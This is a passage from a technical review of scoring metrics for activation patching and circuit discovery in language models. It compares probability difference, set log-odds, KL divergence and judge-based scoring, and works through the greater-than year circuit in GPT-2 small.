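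A patch on the corrupted run could halve the probability of each of the five years and give the remaining 0.50 to a comma. The ratio of right to wrong years would be unchanged, so the patch would have restored none of the comparison, but the scores give different results for this patch.

| Score | Before | After | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference, whole vocabulary | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
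| Probability difference, candidates rescaled to sum to 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| $P(S)$, whole vocabulary | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| Set log-odds, right years against wrong years | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Set log-odds, right years against everything else | −1.39 | −2.20 | −0.19 |

The first row is the most worrying because its formula is the one in common use. Halving both terms of a negative difference brings it closer to zero, which looks like progress. If the patch moved all the probability to the comma, its effect would be 0.40. In the noising direction, the same halving would reduce the clean score from 0.90 to 0.45 and look like damage to the comparison.

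Gradient methods inherit the error. Let $s_i$ be 1 for accepted years, −1 for rejected years and 0 for all other tokens. Then

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(s_i - D).$$

For the comma this is $-p_i D$, which is positive whenever $D$ is negative. So when the wrong years have more total probability than the correct ones, a component that promotes commas is scored as if it compared years.

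When neighbouring tokens in the vocabulary absorb a lot of probability, the probability difference shrinks unless the researcher rescales the candidates. The absorbed probability cancels out of a logit difference, and out of set log-odds with the rejected years as the comparison. *Beyond Patching* gives this absorption as an example of when raw logits may mislead, and reports probability difference in addition to logit difference for such cases, but the example favours logit difference.

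To locate the comparison, it is better to score over the candidates alone. The researcher should then also report the candidates' total probability, since a ratio between two sets that together hold 0.001 is little indication of what the model would write. Requiring a minimum total serves the same purpose, and *Test, then Route* requires 0.30 for its two candidates. Scoring over the whole vocabulary makes sense when the question is which components let the model complete the sentence with a valid year at all, because a comma then also counts as a failure.

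### Which scores published work uses

Probability difference has been the conventional score for the year task since 2023. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* kept the score that Hanna and colleagues had used, with the sign reversed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* used logit difference where the right and wrong answers are single tokens, as in the John-and-Mary task, and probability difference for everything else. *Beyond Patching* takes its summed formula from Hanna and colleagues. The following table summarises its account of which score suits each of its tasks.

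| Task | Right answer against wrong answer | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary sentences | One name against another | Yes | Yes |
| Gender bias; gendered pronouns | "he" against "she" | Yes | Yes |
| Verb agreement, binary | "is" against "are" | Yes | Yes |
| Coloured objects | One colour or object against another | Yes | Yes |
| A person's profession | One profession against another | Yes | Yes |
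| A capital's country; a person's country | One country against another | Yes, on the first token | Yes, on the first token |
| Verb agreement, pooled (two tasks) | About 1,100 pairs of verb forms | Approximation only | Yes, summed over the pool |
| Years; prices | All higher numbers against all others | Approximation only | Yes, summed over the set |

Scoring only the first token of a name such as "Turkmenistan" works as long as the names of the two countries being compared begin with different tokens. If they share a first token, both differences are zero in every run.

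"Approximation only" covers two different situations. For the pooled verbs, the stand-in pair is "is" and "are", and changing the subject from singular to plural reverses which one is right. For years, the pair is 01 and the year just above the start year. With a start year of 1760, a model that did the task perfectly would prefer 61 to 01 on both the original prompt and the corrupted one, which starts in 1701.

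*Beyond Patching* states that a working circuit should give a positive logit difference on the clean prompt and a negative one on the corrupted prompt. This is reasonable for "is" and "are", but the relation "later than" doesn't imply it for 61 and 01. If the logit difference does fall, it likely has other causes. In the clean prompt, 61 is one year after the war began. In the corrupted prompt, it is 60 years after, well outside the range of durations to which GPT-2 small gives high probability. The heads that pass on the start year also raise the logit of that year, which is 01 in the corrupted prompt. The difference between the two runs may therefore largely reflect expected duration and copying.

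This could also explain why the gap in Pythia-160M was small enough to make the normalised scores unstable, though nobody seems to have tested it. The summed probability difference does not have this weakness, because the years from 02 to 60 are wrong for the clean prompt and right for the corrupted one.

The paper's comparison of components across tasks also uses the logit difference between target tokens. The gains for heads 9.1 and 10.7 on years and prices therefore appear to depend on the single-token approximation. Anyone repeating the experiment could compute the set log-odds from the same logits, with almost no extra computation, and see whether the gains remain.

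## Scoring the full output distribution or the generated answers

The set scores require a list of accepted answers, each one token long. A researcher can do without the list by comparing the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run. For longer answers, the researcher can let the patched model write out its answer and check it with a rule.

### KL divergence from the clean run

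For a run with output distribution $P$, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the clean run is

$$D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_i P_{\text{clean}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(i)}{P(i)},$$

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and tokens that are likely in the clean run count most.

In the running example, the divergence is 1.40 for the corrupted run, 0.52 after patch A and 1.94 after patch B. Zhang and Nanda define the effect of a patch as how much it lowers the divergence. Dividing this by the corrupted run's divergence gives a normalised effect of 0.63 for A and −0.39 for B. On the set scores, A scored 0.93 or 0.83 and B scored 0.

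The scores differ because KL divergence also covers how the model divides its probability within each set. It splits exactly into three parts:

$$D = D_{\text{totals}} + P_{\text{clean}}(S)\,D_S + P_{\text{clean}}(R)\,D_R$$

$D_{\text{totals}}$ compares only the total probabilities of right and wrong years. $D_S$ compares the shares of the individual right years, and $D_R$ compares the shares of the individual wrong years. The table gives the three terms of the sum, which may not add up exactly because of rounding.

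| Run | Right against wrong | Among right years | Among wrong years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 1.34 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| Patch A | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Patch B | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 1.94 |

Patch A removes 99 per cent of the first term, but its overall score is much lower because it favours 61, whereas the clean run favours 65. Patch B leaves the first term unchanged, so its negative effect comes entirely from shifting probability among the valid years.

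Matching the full output distribution also means matching the clean run's errors. If a patch kept the relative probabilities of the correct years but cut the probabilities of the wrong answers 05 and 55 to 0.001 each, the model would be right more often than in the clean run, but the patch would score 0.92 instead of 1. A patch can also lose score for changing style, such as how often the model continues with a comma instead of a number.

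As with logit difference, damage can score as an improvement when the corrupted run is confidently wrong. A patch that flattened the output to 0.20 for each of the five years would have a normalised effect of 0.70, more than patch A. The flat distribution scores 0.41 on set log-odds, well below A's 0.83. The problem is smaller with a real vocabulary, because damage that spreads probability over thousands of irrelevant words raises the divergence.

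KL divergence handles the comma example well. The patch that moved half of the probability to a comma scores −0.50, compared with 0.20 on the probability difference.

KL divergence is therefore the natural choice when the claim is that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, or when nobody can say in advance which outputs are right. It is a poor choice for finding the components that keep the end year after the start year, because it doesn't separate them from the components that set the expected length of a war. If a list of right answers exists, the first term of the split can be used as a score on its own.

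### Circuit discovery with KL divergence

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the best-known method that uses this score. ACDC works through the model's connections from the output back to the input. It replaces the activation on each connection with one from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if this raises the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold. The paper also adapted Subnetwork Probing, an older method that learns which components to keep, to use the same score.

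The ACDC paper favours KL divergence mainly because the alternatives can overshoot. In one run on the John-and-Mary task with an early version of ACDC, the logit difference of the shrinking circuit ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while that of the known circuit was 3.55. If the aim is to match the model, ACDC will remove components it would otherwise have kept when the circuit is already above the target. KL divergence avoids this problem because it cannot fall below zero. The paper calls it the least flawed score tested, though it did poorly on one task, completing the documentation of a Python function.

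Heimersheim and Nanda add that KL divergence penalises deviations in either direction, which helps with components that work against the right answer, but it also tracks variation that the researcher may not care about. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with token replacement on the John-and-Mary task, KL divergence detected both heads that work against the right name, including one that probability missed. With noise, however, it also marked head 0.10 as harmful, although earlier work had found that this head helps.

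*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores circuits by logit difference rather than by the full output distribution. To account for overshooting, where a circuit scores higher than the full model, it separately measures how far the circuit's score is from the model's in either direction, across many circuit sizes.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the one with the better KL divergence score also gave better answers on new prompts. The circuits came from four discovery methods and covered four tasks in pretrained language models. For the year task, the better circuit was the one that more often predicted a year later than the start year. For the other tasks, it was the one that more often agreed with the full model's answer, right or wrong. The circuit with the better KL score gave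 worse answers in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the discovery method.

KL divergence did only slightly worse than the other two metrics. Pooled over the methods, the error rates were 18.0 per cent for KL divergence, 17.6 for probability difference and 16.4 for logit difference (which on the year task uses the averaged logits described in the previous section). Many of the mistakes were also small. The average loss from choosing the wrong circuit was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points, or about one or two of the 100 test prompts.

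The choice of replacement activations can matter much more than the formula. Geng and colleagues made circuits for the year task by swapping connections in and out of the known circuit, then compared them in pairs. Ranking by KL divergence was wrong for 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and for 53.4 per cent when they were zeros, with an average loss of 25.5 points. They think that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the circuit's inputs, so a score can favour a circuit that performs well on those unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original activations reversed the preference in 96 of 100 selected misranked pairs. They tried up to 50 combinations per pair, which made finding a reversal easier, but they counted only reversals that also held on new prompts.

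A low divergence does not identify a unique circuit either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC with KL divergence on a copying task in five Pythia models, using prompts with common or rare words, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits looked different for different word frequencies, but connections found with words from one frequency band also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

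KL divergence also becomes unstable when the model is nearly certain. Suppose the clean run gives one of two answers a probability of 0.99. A patch that lowers it to 0.01 produces a divergence of 4.5, and one that lowers it to 0.0001 produces 9.1, although the answer is very unlikely in both cases. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) encountered this kind of instability in a model that reinforcement learning had made almost deterministic, and switched to gradient-based measures for that model.

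### Generating answers and checking them

All the scores so far use next-token probabilities. The alternative is to have the patched model generate answers and check each one against a rule. The acceptance rate is the share of answers that satisfy the rule.

Scoring the generated answer matters when the first token does not settle whether the answer is right. After "The bridge is longer than 300 metres. Its length is", the answer "350 metres" is acceptable but "350 feet" is not. "0.4 km" is also right, although it begins with a zero. A program can extract the number, convert the unit and compare the result with 300 metres. For a war that began in 1760, it can also accept "1765", "the spring of 1765" and "five years later" as end dates, which no list of single tokens could do.

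The rule can extract the wrong answer. For example, a rule that takes the last number will extract 5 instead of 1765 from "It ended in 1765, after 5 years". A patch may also change how the model phrases its answers, so the researcher should check the rule by hand on outputs from the clean, corrupted and patched runs.

The main cost is sampling error. If the true acceptance rate is $p$ and the researcher draws $n$ independent answers, the standard error is

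$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a rate near 0.5, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.05. To detect a difference $d$ between two runs with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, each run needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

answers. For a difference of 0.05 near $p = 0.5$, that is about 1,570 each, and for a difference of 0.10 about 390.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Testing each one for an effect of 0.05 would take about 226,000 answers, plus those for the unpatched run, and about seven heads would pass the test by chance even if none had an effect. Generating answers is therefore better for confirming a few components than for searching through all of them.

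For the two-digit years, sampling answers adds no information beyond the output probabilities. If the model samples from its unaltered probabilities, the expected acceptance rate is $P(S)$, which is 0.90 after patch A and 0.20 after patch B, and a single forward pass gives each number exactly. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes the sampling noise but leaves only one pass-or-fail result per prompt, so it misses partial effects just as counting accepted top tokens does.

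### Scoring whole answers without generating them

A middle course is to supply a complete answer and compute how probable the model finds it. *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, from September 2026, does this for two models that read values off bar charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. For a chart $x$, a question $q$ and an answer made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the score is

$$S_x(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

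Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. The study computes these probabilities for the number that is correct for the original chart and for the number that is correct for the altered chart. The difference between the two is the margin, and the study reports each patch's normalised effect on it.

In one experiment, the researchers changed the height of a bar by one tick of the axis. They then patched the image positions of either the changed part around the bar's top or the part whose pixels were the same in both charts. Over 500 pairs, patching the changed part restored 0.78 of the margin in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Patching the identical part still restored 0.33 and 0.49, presumably because the image encoder had already spread information about the bar's height to neighbouring positions.

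In another experiment, the researchers swapped the entries in the chart's legend. Patching the legend's image positions worked best in the early layers, while the question words that name the data series became important in the middle layers. When the researchers restored the legend in the early layers and then reset those words to their altered state in deeper layers, the legend patch lost part of its effect. This is better evidence that the later states contribute to the effect than the two separate maps alone.

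The score covers every digit and has no sampling noise, but it compares only two designated numbers, so it would not show if a patch made the model write a third. That is acceptable for a chart, but for the war, comparing 1765 with 1755 would have all the same problems as using a fixed token.

Adding up the probabilities of all accepted sequences avoids this, and it can be cheap. Suppose a model's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits. For a start year of 1760, and provided that a second digit always follows the first, the total probability of the accepted years is

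$$P(S) = P(7) + P(8) + P(9) + P(6)\,[1 - P(0 \mid 6)].$$

This takes two runs with the patch in place, one on the prompt and one on the prompt with a 6 added. The method works as long as someone can list the accepted answers, which is hard when the model may also write "five years later".

### Patching reasoning states into a direct answer

When answers are long, researchers have to generate them before scoring. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using school-level arithmetic problems with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The model reasoned step by step in the donor run and was prompted to give only the final number in the recipient run. The researchers copied the state of one reasoning token from the donor run into the last position of the recipient prompt, at the same layer, then generated up to 400 tokens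 with greedy decoding. They counted the patch as successful if the last number in the generated text exactly matched the right answer.

Llama answered 8.7 per cent of the 1,319 problems correctly without reasoning and 84.6 per cent with it. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5 per cent of the problems, including most of those the model had got wrong while reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single state often contains enough information to solve the problem.

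The 99.5 per cent figure calls for caution because a problem counts as a success if any one of its many patches succeeds. Each problem allowed one patch for every reasoning token at about half of the layers. If a patch succeeded by luck 1 per cent of the time, 300 independent attempts would produce at least one success for 95 per cent of problems. The average success rate per patch, which was between 18 and 33 per cent depending on the layer, is more informative.

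As a control, the team took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each inserted state with a random vector of the same length. Of these, 20.7 per cent still led to the right answer. So the content of the state matters, but random vectors still succeeded more than 100 times per problem on average. It would be useful to know the share of problems for which at least one random vector succeeds, since that is the proper comparison for the 99.5 per cent.

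Generation also lets the model do new work after the patch. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted the outputs by type and found that a patched Llama was right 62.5 per cent of the time when it wrote out full reasoning despite the instruction not to, but 10.8 per cent of the time when it gave only a final answer. The unpatched figure was 8.7 per cent. Many patches may therefore have succeeded by switching the model back to step-by-step reasoning rather than by carrying over a solution, and an acceptance rate cannot distinguish the two.

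The length limit also affects which locations do best. With generous limits, the best single location among the earliest quarter of the reasoning tokens recovered 71 to 80 per cent of the problems, against at most 24 per cent for any later quarter. With a limit below 25 tokens, the last quarter did best. A study that reports an acceptance rate should therefore also report the length limit.

### Open-ended text and the judge's errors

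For a letter of condolence there is no rule to apply, so a person or another language model has to judge the output. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of good texts and 20 per cent of bad ones. If the true share of good texts is $g$, the judge accepts

$$0.90\,g + 0.20\,(1 - g) = 0.20 + 0.70\,g.$$

A patch that raises $g$ from 0.20 to 0.90 then appears to raise it from 0.34 to 0.83. The measured difference is 70 per cent of the true one, so detecting it takes about twice as many samples. The normalised effect stays the same, because the errors shrink its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

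That cancellation requires equal error rates in all runs. Suppose a patch leaves the quality at 0.20 but makes the texts longer, and the judge now accepts 30 per cent of the bad ones. The acceptance rate rises from 0.34 to 0.42. If the clean run has a quality of 0.95, the patched component gets a normalised effect of 0.15, even though it only affects length.

Model judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and text like their own. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of personalised writing that did not involve patching, fixed the judge's instructions in advance, hid which system had produced each text, shuffled the order and had every text judged three times. The judge was fairly consistent, but the effects it found did not always go in the same direction as those found by human reviewers. Repeating the judgement reduces random error but does not remove a bias that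 all the repeats share.

Few patching studies still appear to score generated text with a judge. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of interventions on activations, comes close by reporting how often models refuse a request, which is a property of the whole reply. It also tested whether its results depended on the language model that wrote the test prompts. Replacing Mistral Large with GPT-4o reversed the order of some closely matched methods but did not change the overall ranking. Comparing two judges in the same way would be just as easy.

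For a patching study, the most useful check is to have people rate a random sample of texts from each run without knowing which run they came from. The researcher can then estimate the judge's two error rates for each of the clean, corrupted and patched runs. If the rates differ between runs, a correction has to use each run's own rates. A patch whose effect disappears after this correction changed something that raises the judge's scores, such as length, without making the text better.

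## A worked case: locating greater-than in GPT-2 small

In the 2023 study that the year task comes from, Hanna and colleagues used a set score, the probability difference, to check that GPT-2 small could do the task, to find the components responsible and to test the resulting circuit. The model is tiny by present standards, but later researchers have studied the same task with other methods, so the results can be compared.

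The unpatched model's probability difference averaged 81.7 per cent over 10,000 prompts. If all the probability were on two-digit years, about 91 per cent of it would be on years after the start year. Of the model's five most likely answers to each prompt, 98.6 per cent were valid.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 small always answers 99, regardless of the start year. They measured cutoff sharpness, the probability of the year just above the start year minus that of the year just below it. A model that always answered 99 would score zero for every start year except 98. GPT-2 small averaged 6.0 per cent, so its answers depend on the start year.

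### Working backwards from the output

The researchers used path patching on one component at a time, with activations from the 1701 version of each prompt. To save computation, they measured the change in probability difference on only 490 prompts.

They first tested the direct connections from all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers to the output. These are the only components that could carry the start year to the output directly, since the only other contribution at the last position is the embedding of the last token. The largest effects came from head 9.1 and MLP layers 8 to 11, the last four in the model (counting from zero).

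MLP layers cannot access earlier positions in the prompt, so attention heads have to move the start year to the end. To find these heads, the researchers looked for components that act through each of the four MLP layers, starting with the last. For layer 10, they had to corrupt two paths at once, because that layer affects the output both directly and through layer 11.

| Receiving component | Main contributors |
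|---|---|
| Output | MLP layers 8, 9, 10 and 11; head 9.1 |
| MLP layer 11 | MLP layers 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP layer 10 | MLP layers 8 and 9 |
| MLP layer 9 | MLP layer 8; head 9.1 |
| MLP layer 8 | Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |

Many of the heads also had weak direct effects on the output, so the researchers added those connections. The circuit then had four MLP layers and seven heads. The paper gives no numerical threshold for including a component, so the circuit's boundary is partly a matter of judgement.

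### What the heads carry and what the MLP layers add

To interpret the components, Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. The result shows which tokens' logits the component raises.

The heads in the circuit raise the logit of the start year itself, so they appear to copy it to the end of the prompt without comparing it with anything. The comparison first appears in MLP layers 9 and 10, which raise the logits of years after the start year. Layer 11 does much the same, with the limit of about 50 years mentioned earlier.

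Layer 8 differs in that its output singles out the start year but does not favour later years. The researchers suspected that it acts mainly by providing input to the later MLP layers, so they corrupted its direct and indirect paths separately, and did the same for the other layers.

| MLP layer | Performance drop, direct path corrupted | Performance drop, indirect paths corrupted |
|---|---|---|
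| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 is the last layer, so it can only affect the output directly. The results suggest that layer 8 prepares information, layer 10 mostly writes to the output and layer 9 does both. The direct effects of these three layers already add up to 98 per cent without layer 11, so the percentages are not shares of a total.

### Many neurons together make the comparison

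The researchers then patched the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10. Most had almost no effect on the probability difference. Even the most important ones did not compare years on their own, and the architecture explains why. If we ignore the final normalisation, the amount that neuron $n$ adds to the logit of year $y$ when the start year is $s$ is

$$c_n(s, y) = a_n(s)\,(w_n \cdot u_y),$$

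where $a_n(s)$ is the neuron's activation, $w_n$ its output weights and $u_y$ the vector that converts the residual stream into the logit of $y$. Changing the start year changes only $a_n(s)$, which scales the whole pattern over end years up or down. A comparison needs the pattern itself to change, because the point where wrong years give way to right ones moves with the start year.

Two neurons can do better than one. Suppose neuron A is always active and adds −1, −1 and +1 to the logits of 10, 40 and 80. Neuron B is active only for early start years and adds 2 to the logit of 40. With a start year of 60, only A is active, and it correctly favours 80 alone. With a start year of 20, both are active and their effects add up to −1, +1 and +1, which correctly favours 40 and 80.

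In GPT-2 small, the summed effect of the ten most important neurons in layer 10 is an imperfect greater-than comparison, which becomes sharper with the top 100 or 200. Some of these neurons have simple patterns; the fourth most important, for example, raises the logits of later years whatever the start year is. This analysis used the logit lens, which leaves out the final normalisation, so Hanna and colleagues repeated it with path patching and found that only the size of the effects changed.

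The tenth neuron lowers the logits of all end years when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century. If it lowers them all equally, it does not make right years more likely relative to wrong ones. It could still raise the probability difference by moving probability from numbers to other tokens, as in the earlier example with the comma. Ranking the neurons by set log-odds would show whether this neuron belongs in the top ten.

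### Two tests of the circuit

To test the whole circuit, the researchers ran the model with the true start year available only along the circuit's paths. All other paths carried input from the 1701 prompts, so the circuit's MLP layers still received some misleading input from components outside the circuit. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, which the researchers report as 89.5 per cent of the original (the rounded figures give 89.0).

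Unlike a normalised effect, this percentage does not account for the fully corrupted run, but the difference is small here. The normalised effect would be 0.89 if the corrupted score were zero, and higher if it were negative. For example, a corrupted score of −36.6 per cent would give 0.92.

The result supports sufficiency in the sense that the circuit's paths preserve most of the preference for later years when the other paths carry 01 activations. The circuit does not reproduce the model's full distribution, since cutoff sharpness rose from 6 to 8 per cent.

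In the opposite test, only the circuit received input from the 1701 prompts, and the probability difference fell to −36.6 per cent. At least part of the circuit is therefore necessary for the task, but corrupting all the parts together cannot show that each one is. The score is also far below the uniform baseline of about −2 per cent, which suggests that the circuit was favouring years after 01, whether or not they were correct, rather than the model simply losing the ability to compare years.

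Hanna and colleagues also tried other circuits of similar size and location. Performance was very low if no path remained from the input through the circuit's heads and MLP layers to the output. If at least one such path remained, performance improved with each additional component shared with the original circuit, and the MLP layers mattered most.

The circuit also extends back to the input. The heads get their information about the start year mainly from MLP layers 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, all acting at the position of the start year. Restricting the heads' keys and values to these components lowered the probability difference only from 72.7 to 71.5 per cent.

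### How the start year is represented

It is less clear how the MLP layers use the information they receive. Hanna and colleagues projected the input to these layers onto its two main directions of variation and found that the prompts were ordered by start year. The outputs of relevant heads showed the same order, while those of an irrelevant head did not. The embeddings of the year tokens already have much of this order, although 02 to 09 form a separate cluster.

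The interventions gave little support for the idea that the model compares numbers using an ordered representation. Removing the main directions hardly changed performance. The researchers also removed the start year from the heads' outputs with LEACE, a method that erases whatever a linear classifier could use to recover a given property. This left the probability difference at 64.7 per cent, about four fifths of the original 81.7 per cent.

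This is hard to explain if the heads simply pass on the year as a raised logit, since a linear readout should be able to detect that. The MLP layers may use a non-linear trace of the year, or receive the year from other heads. The method of erasure also matters, because treating the year as a single number would remove much less than treating it as 97 separate categories. The paper does not state which the researchers did.

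### Other prompts that call for a larger number

The researchers also ran the price test described earlier on two other prompts where a larger number is a reasonable continuation. The table gives the share of performance that remained when they corrupted every connection outside the year circuit. YY stands for the starting number.

| Prompt | Year circuit | With added components |
|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% | |
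| "The price of that [noun] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% | |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% | 90.3% |

The components added for the number sequence are MLP layer 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11. The researchers chose them after patching on that same task, so the 90.3 per cent describes the enlarged circuit but does not test a prediction. All three prompts rely on MLP layers 8 to 11 and on heads that carry the starting number.

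However, the circuit does not compare numbers in general. On "17YY is smaller than 17", the model always repeated YY, and patching found an entirely different set of heads and MLP layers. The model also uses the circuit on some prompts that call for a smaller number, and gets them wrong. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is between memorisation and general arithmetic. The MLP layers could contain a lookup table of which years follow which, with the heads supplying the entry to look up.

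### Stricter tests and other replacement activations

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits, including this one, through formal statistical tests. The year circuit failed all three of their strictest tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. This failure is unsurprising, given that the circuit's average was nine points lower in 2023.
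- **Independence.** Once the circuit is corrupted, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get a baseline, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

The independence failure may be partly an artefact of the task. As the uniform baseline showed, even a model that ignores the prompt scores higher for early start years than for late ones. If the full model's score also varies with the start year, it will be related to the remaining components' score even if those components carry no information about the start year. Testing for independence within each start year would remove this problem.

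The minimality result is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the circuit's connections without making it less faithful to the model. They measured faithfulness by the squared difference between the circuit's and the model's scores. Still, the circuit was more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's connections.

Shi and colleagues also compared two ways of knocking out a circuit, inserting activations from the 1701 prompts and setting activations to zero. With zeros, knocking out larger random circuits did progressively more damage relative to knocking out the year circuit. With 1701 activations, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. The score of −36.6 per cent may therefore be lower than that of a fully corrupted run, and a score that low does not by itself measure how much the model depends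 on the circuit. They conclude that a knock-out score alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

The direct evidence on this task thus shows that changing the replacement activations can change the conclusion. Similarly, in Geng and colleagues' experiment with year circuits, described in the previous section, replacing activations with zeros often reversed which of two circuits appeared better.

Some results hold when the method changes. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) traces contributions through the layers analytically and uses average activations to remove components. With all MLP layers active, it gives the 2023 circuit a score of 0.768 and its own circuit 0.761. With most MLP layers removed, it reports 0.727 for the 2023 circuit, but this is the same as Hanna and colleagues' result and may be repeated from their work.

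Equal scores are weak evidence that two circuits contain the same heads. Papers differ even on which heads the 2023 circuit contains. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* includes head 6.1 in its reference circuit, but Hanna and colleagues added that head only for number sequences.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared average activations with activations from individual prompts as replacements on the John-and-Mary task. Activations from individual prompts gave lower scores, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers removed whole components rather than connections. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. Scores of 0.768 with one kind of average and 0.727 with 1701 activations may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

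Rankings of components can be more stable than these scores. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in the John-and-Mary task, replacing activations with zeros, averages, activations from other prompts or random noise. It measured the chance that a true backup head ranks above another head, where 0.5 is guessing. Ablating heads one at a time gave between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement. The paper's own method, which accounts for other ablated heads, gave between 0.941 and 0.974. This stability may not carry over to the greater-than task, but the comparison could be repeated there.

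### Two heads from gradients

*Beyond Patching* (2026) searches for components without using corrupted prompts. For each layer, it takes the gradients for the model's weights, averaged over paraphrases as described earlier, and finds the main directions in which they vary. A component ranks high if it accounts for much of this variation relative to its size and the gradients in its layer point the same way across prompts.

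For years and prices, this method selects heads 9.1 and 10.7. Only 9.1 belongs to the 2023 circuit. The paper says that these two heads alone drive the comparison, citing an effect on the logit difference that exceeds that of random pairs of components by 79.5 standard deviations for years and 46.2 for prices. These figures are large because random pairs have almost no effect. For years, the two heads increase the logit difference by 0.32, as reported earlier, which is much less than the 0.99 from the nine components that help with every task.

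The two heads are therefore better described as specific to the task than as responsible for it. Head 10.7 is also one of the two heads that lower the right name's logit in the John-and-Mary task, which may explain the drop on that task noted earlier.

The paper's main test of its rankings corrupts only attention heads, so it does not settle whether the MLP layers matter. On the year task in GPT-2 small, the spectral method's ranking did about as well in this test as rankings from edge attribution patching. On prices, it did somewhat worse than the versions of edge attribution patching that average gradients over many points. With those versions, corrupting 5 to 15 heads removed about 80 per cent of the effect, while the spectral method needed 20 to 40.

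The results differed in Pythia-160M, where the method found five heads for the year task, in layers 5, 7 and 8, and an MLP component that also helps with verb agreement. The five heads raised the logit difference by 1.01, but a random set of 22 components raised it by 0.46, so moderate increases in this model mean little.

### Sparse features in place of neurons

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to the MLP layers by training cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. A cross-layer transcoder approximates the MLP layers with many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the input to one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The trained version had 589,824 features in total, with about 79 active at a time, and a token accuracy of 59 per cent.

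The researchers selected features using the single prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features that contributed most to its logit. They then varied the start year and used the logit lens to see which end years each feature promoted.

Several features resemble the neurons from 2023. One in layer 8 favours years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. Others are much narrower. One activates only for start years from 6 to 14 and favours end years between about 10 and 30, while another responds only to the start year 11. Goodfire notes that features this narrow look more like entries in a lookup table than the 2023 neurons do. That fits the memorisation account, but choosing features on a prompt with start year 11 also makes features specific to 11 likely to turn up.

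The selection also found features with no obvious connection to the comparison. One favours even end years when the start year is odd, and ranked sixth of 146 features for its contribution to the logit of 20. Another favours multiples of five. Scoring individual tokens naturally picks out such features. For a war that began in 1711, 44 of the 88 valid years are even, so a feature that favours even numbers can raise the logit of 20 without making a valid year more likely. A feature search based on set log-odds would give much less weight to parity and might produce a cleaner match with the 2023 neurons.

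Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts could have the same benefit. The study includes no ablations, so it shows what the features favour but not how much the model's performance depends on them.

### Agreement on components

The table compares the components found in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda's entry comes from the test described earlier, in which they set the start year to 01.

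| Study | Basis for selection | Heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Path patching; probability difference | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1 | 8 to 11 |
| Zhang and Nanda | Patching whole heads; summed probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | Not part of this test |
| *Beyond Patching* | Gradients over paraphrases | 9.1, 10.7 | None in the most specific pair |
| Goodfire | Learned features; individual logits | Not examined | Features often in later layers |

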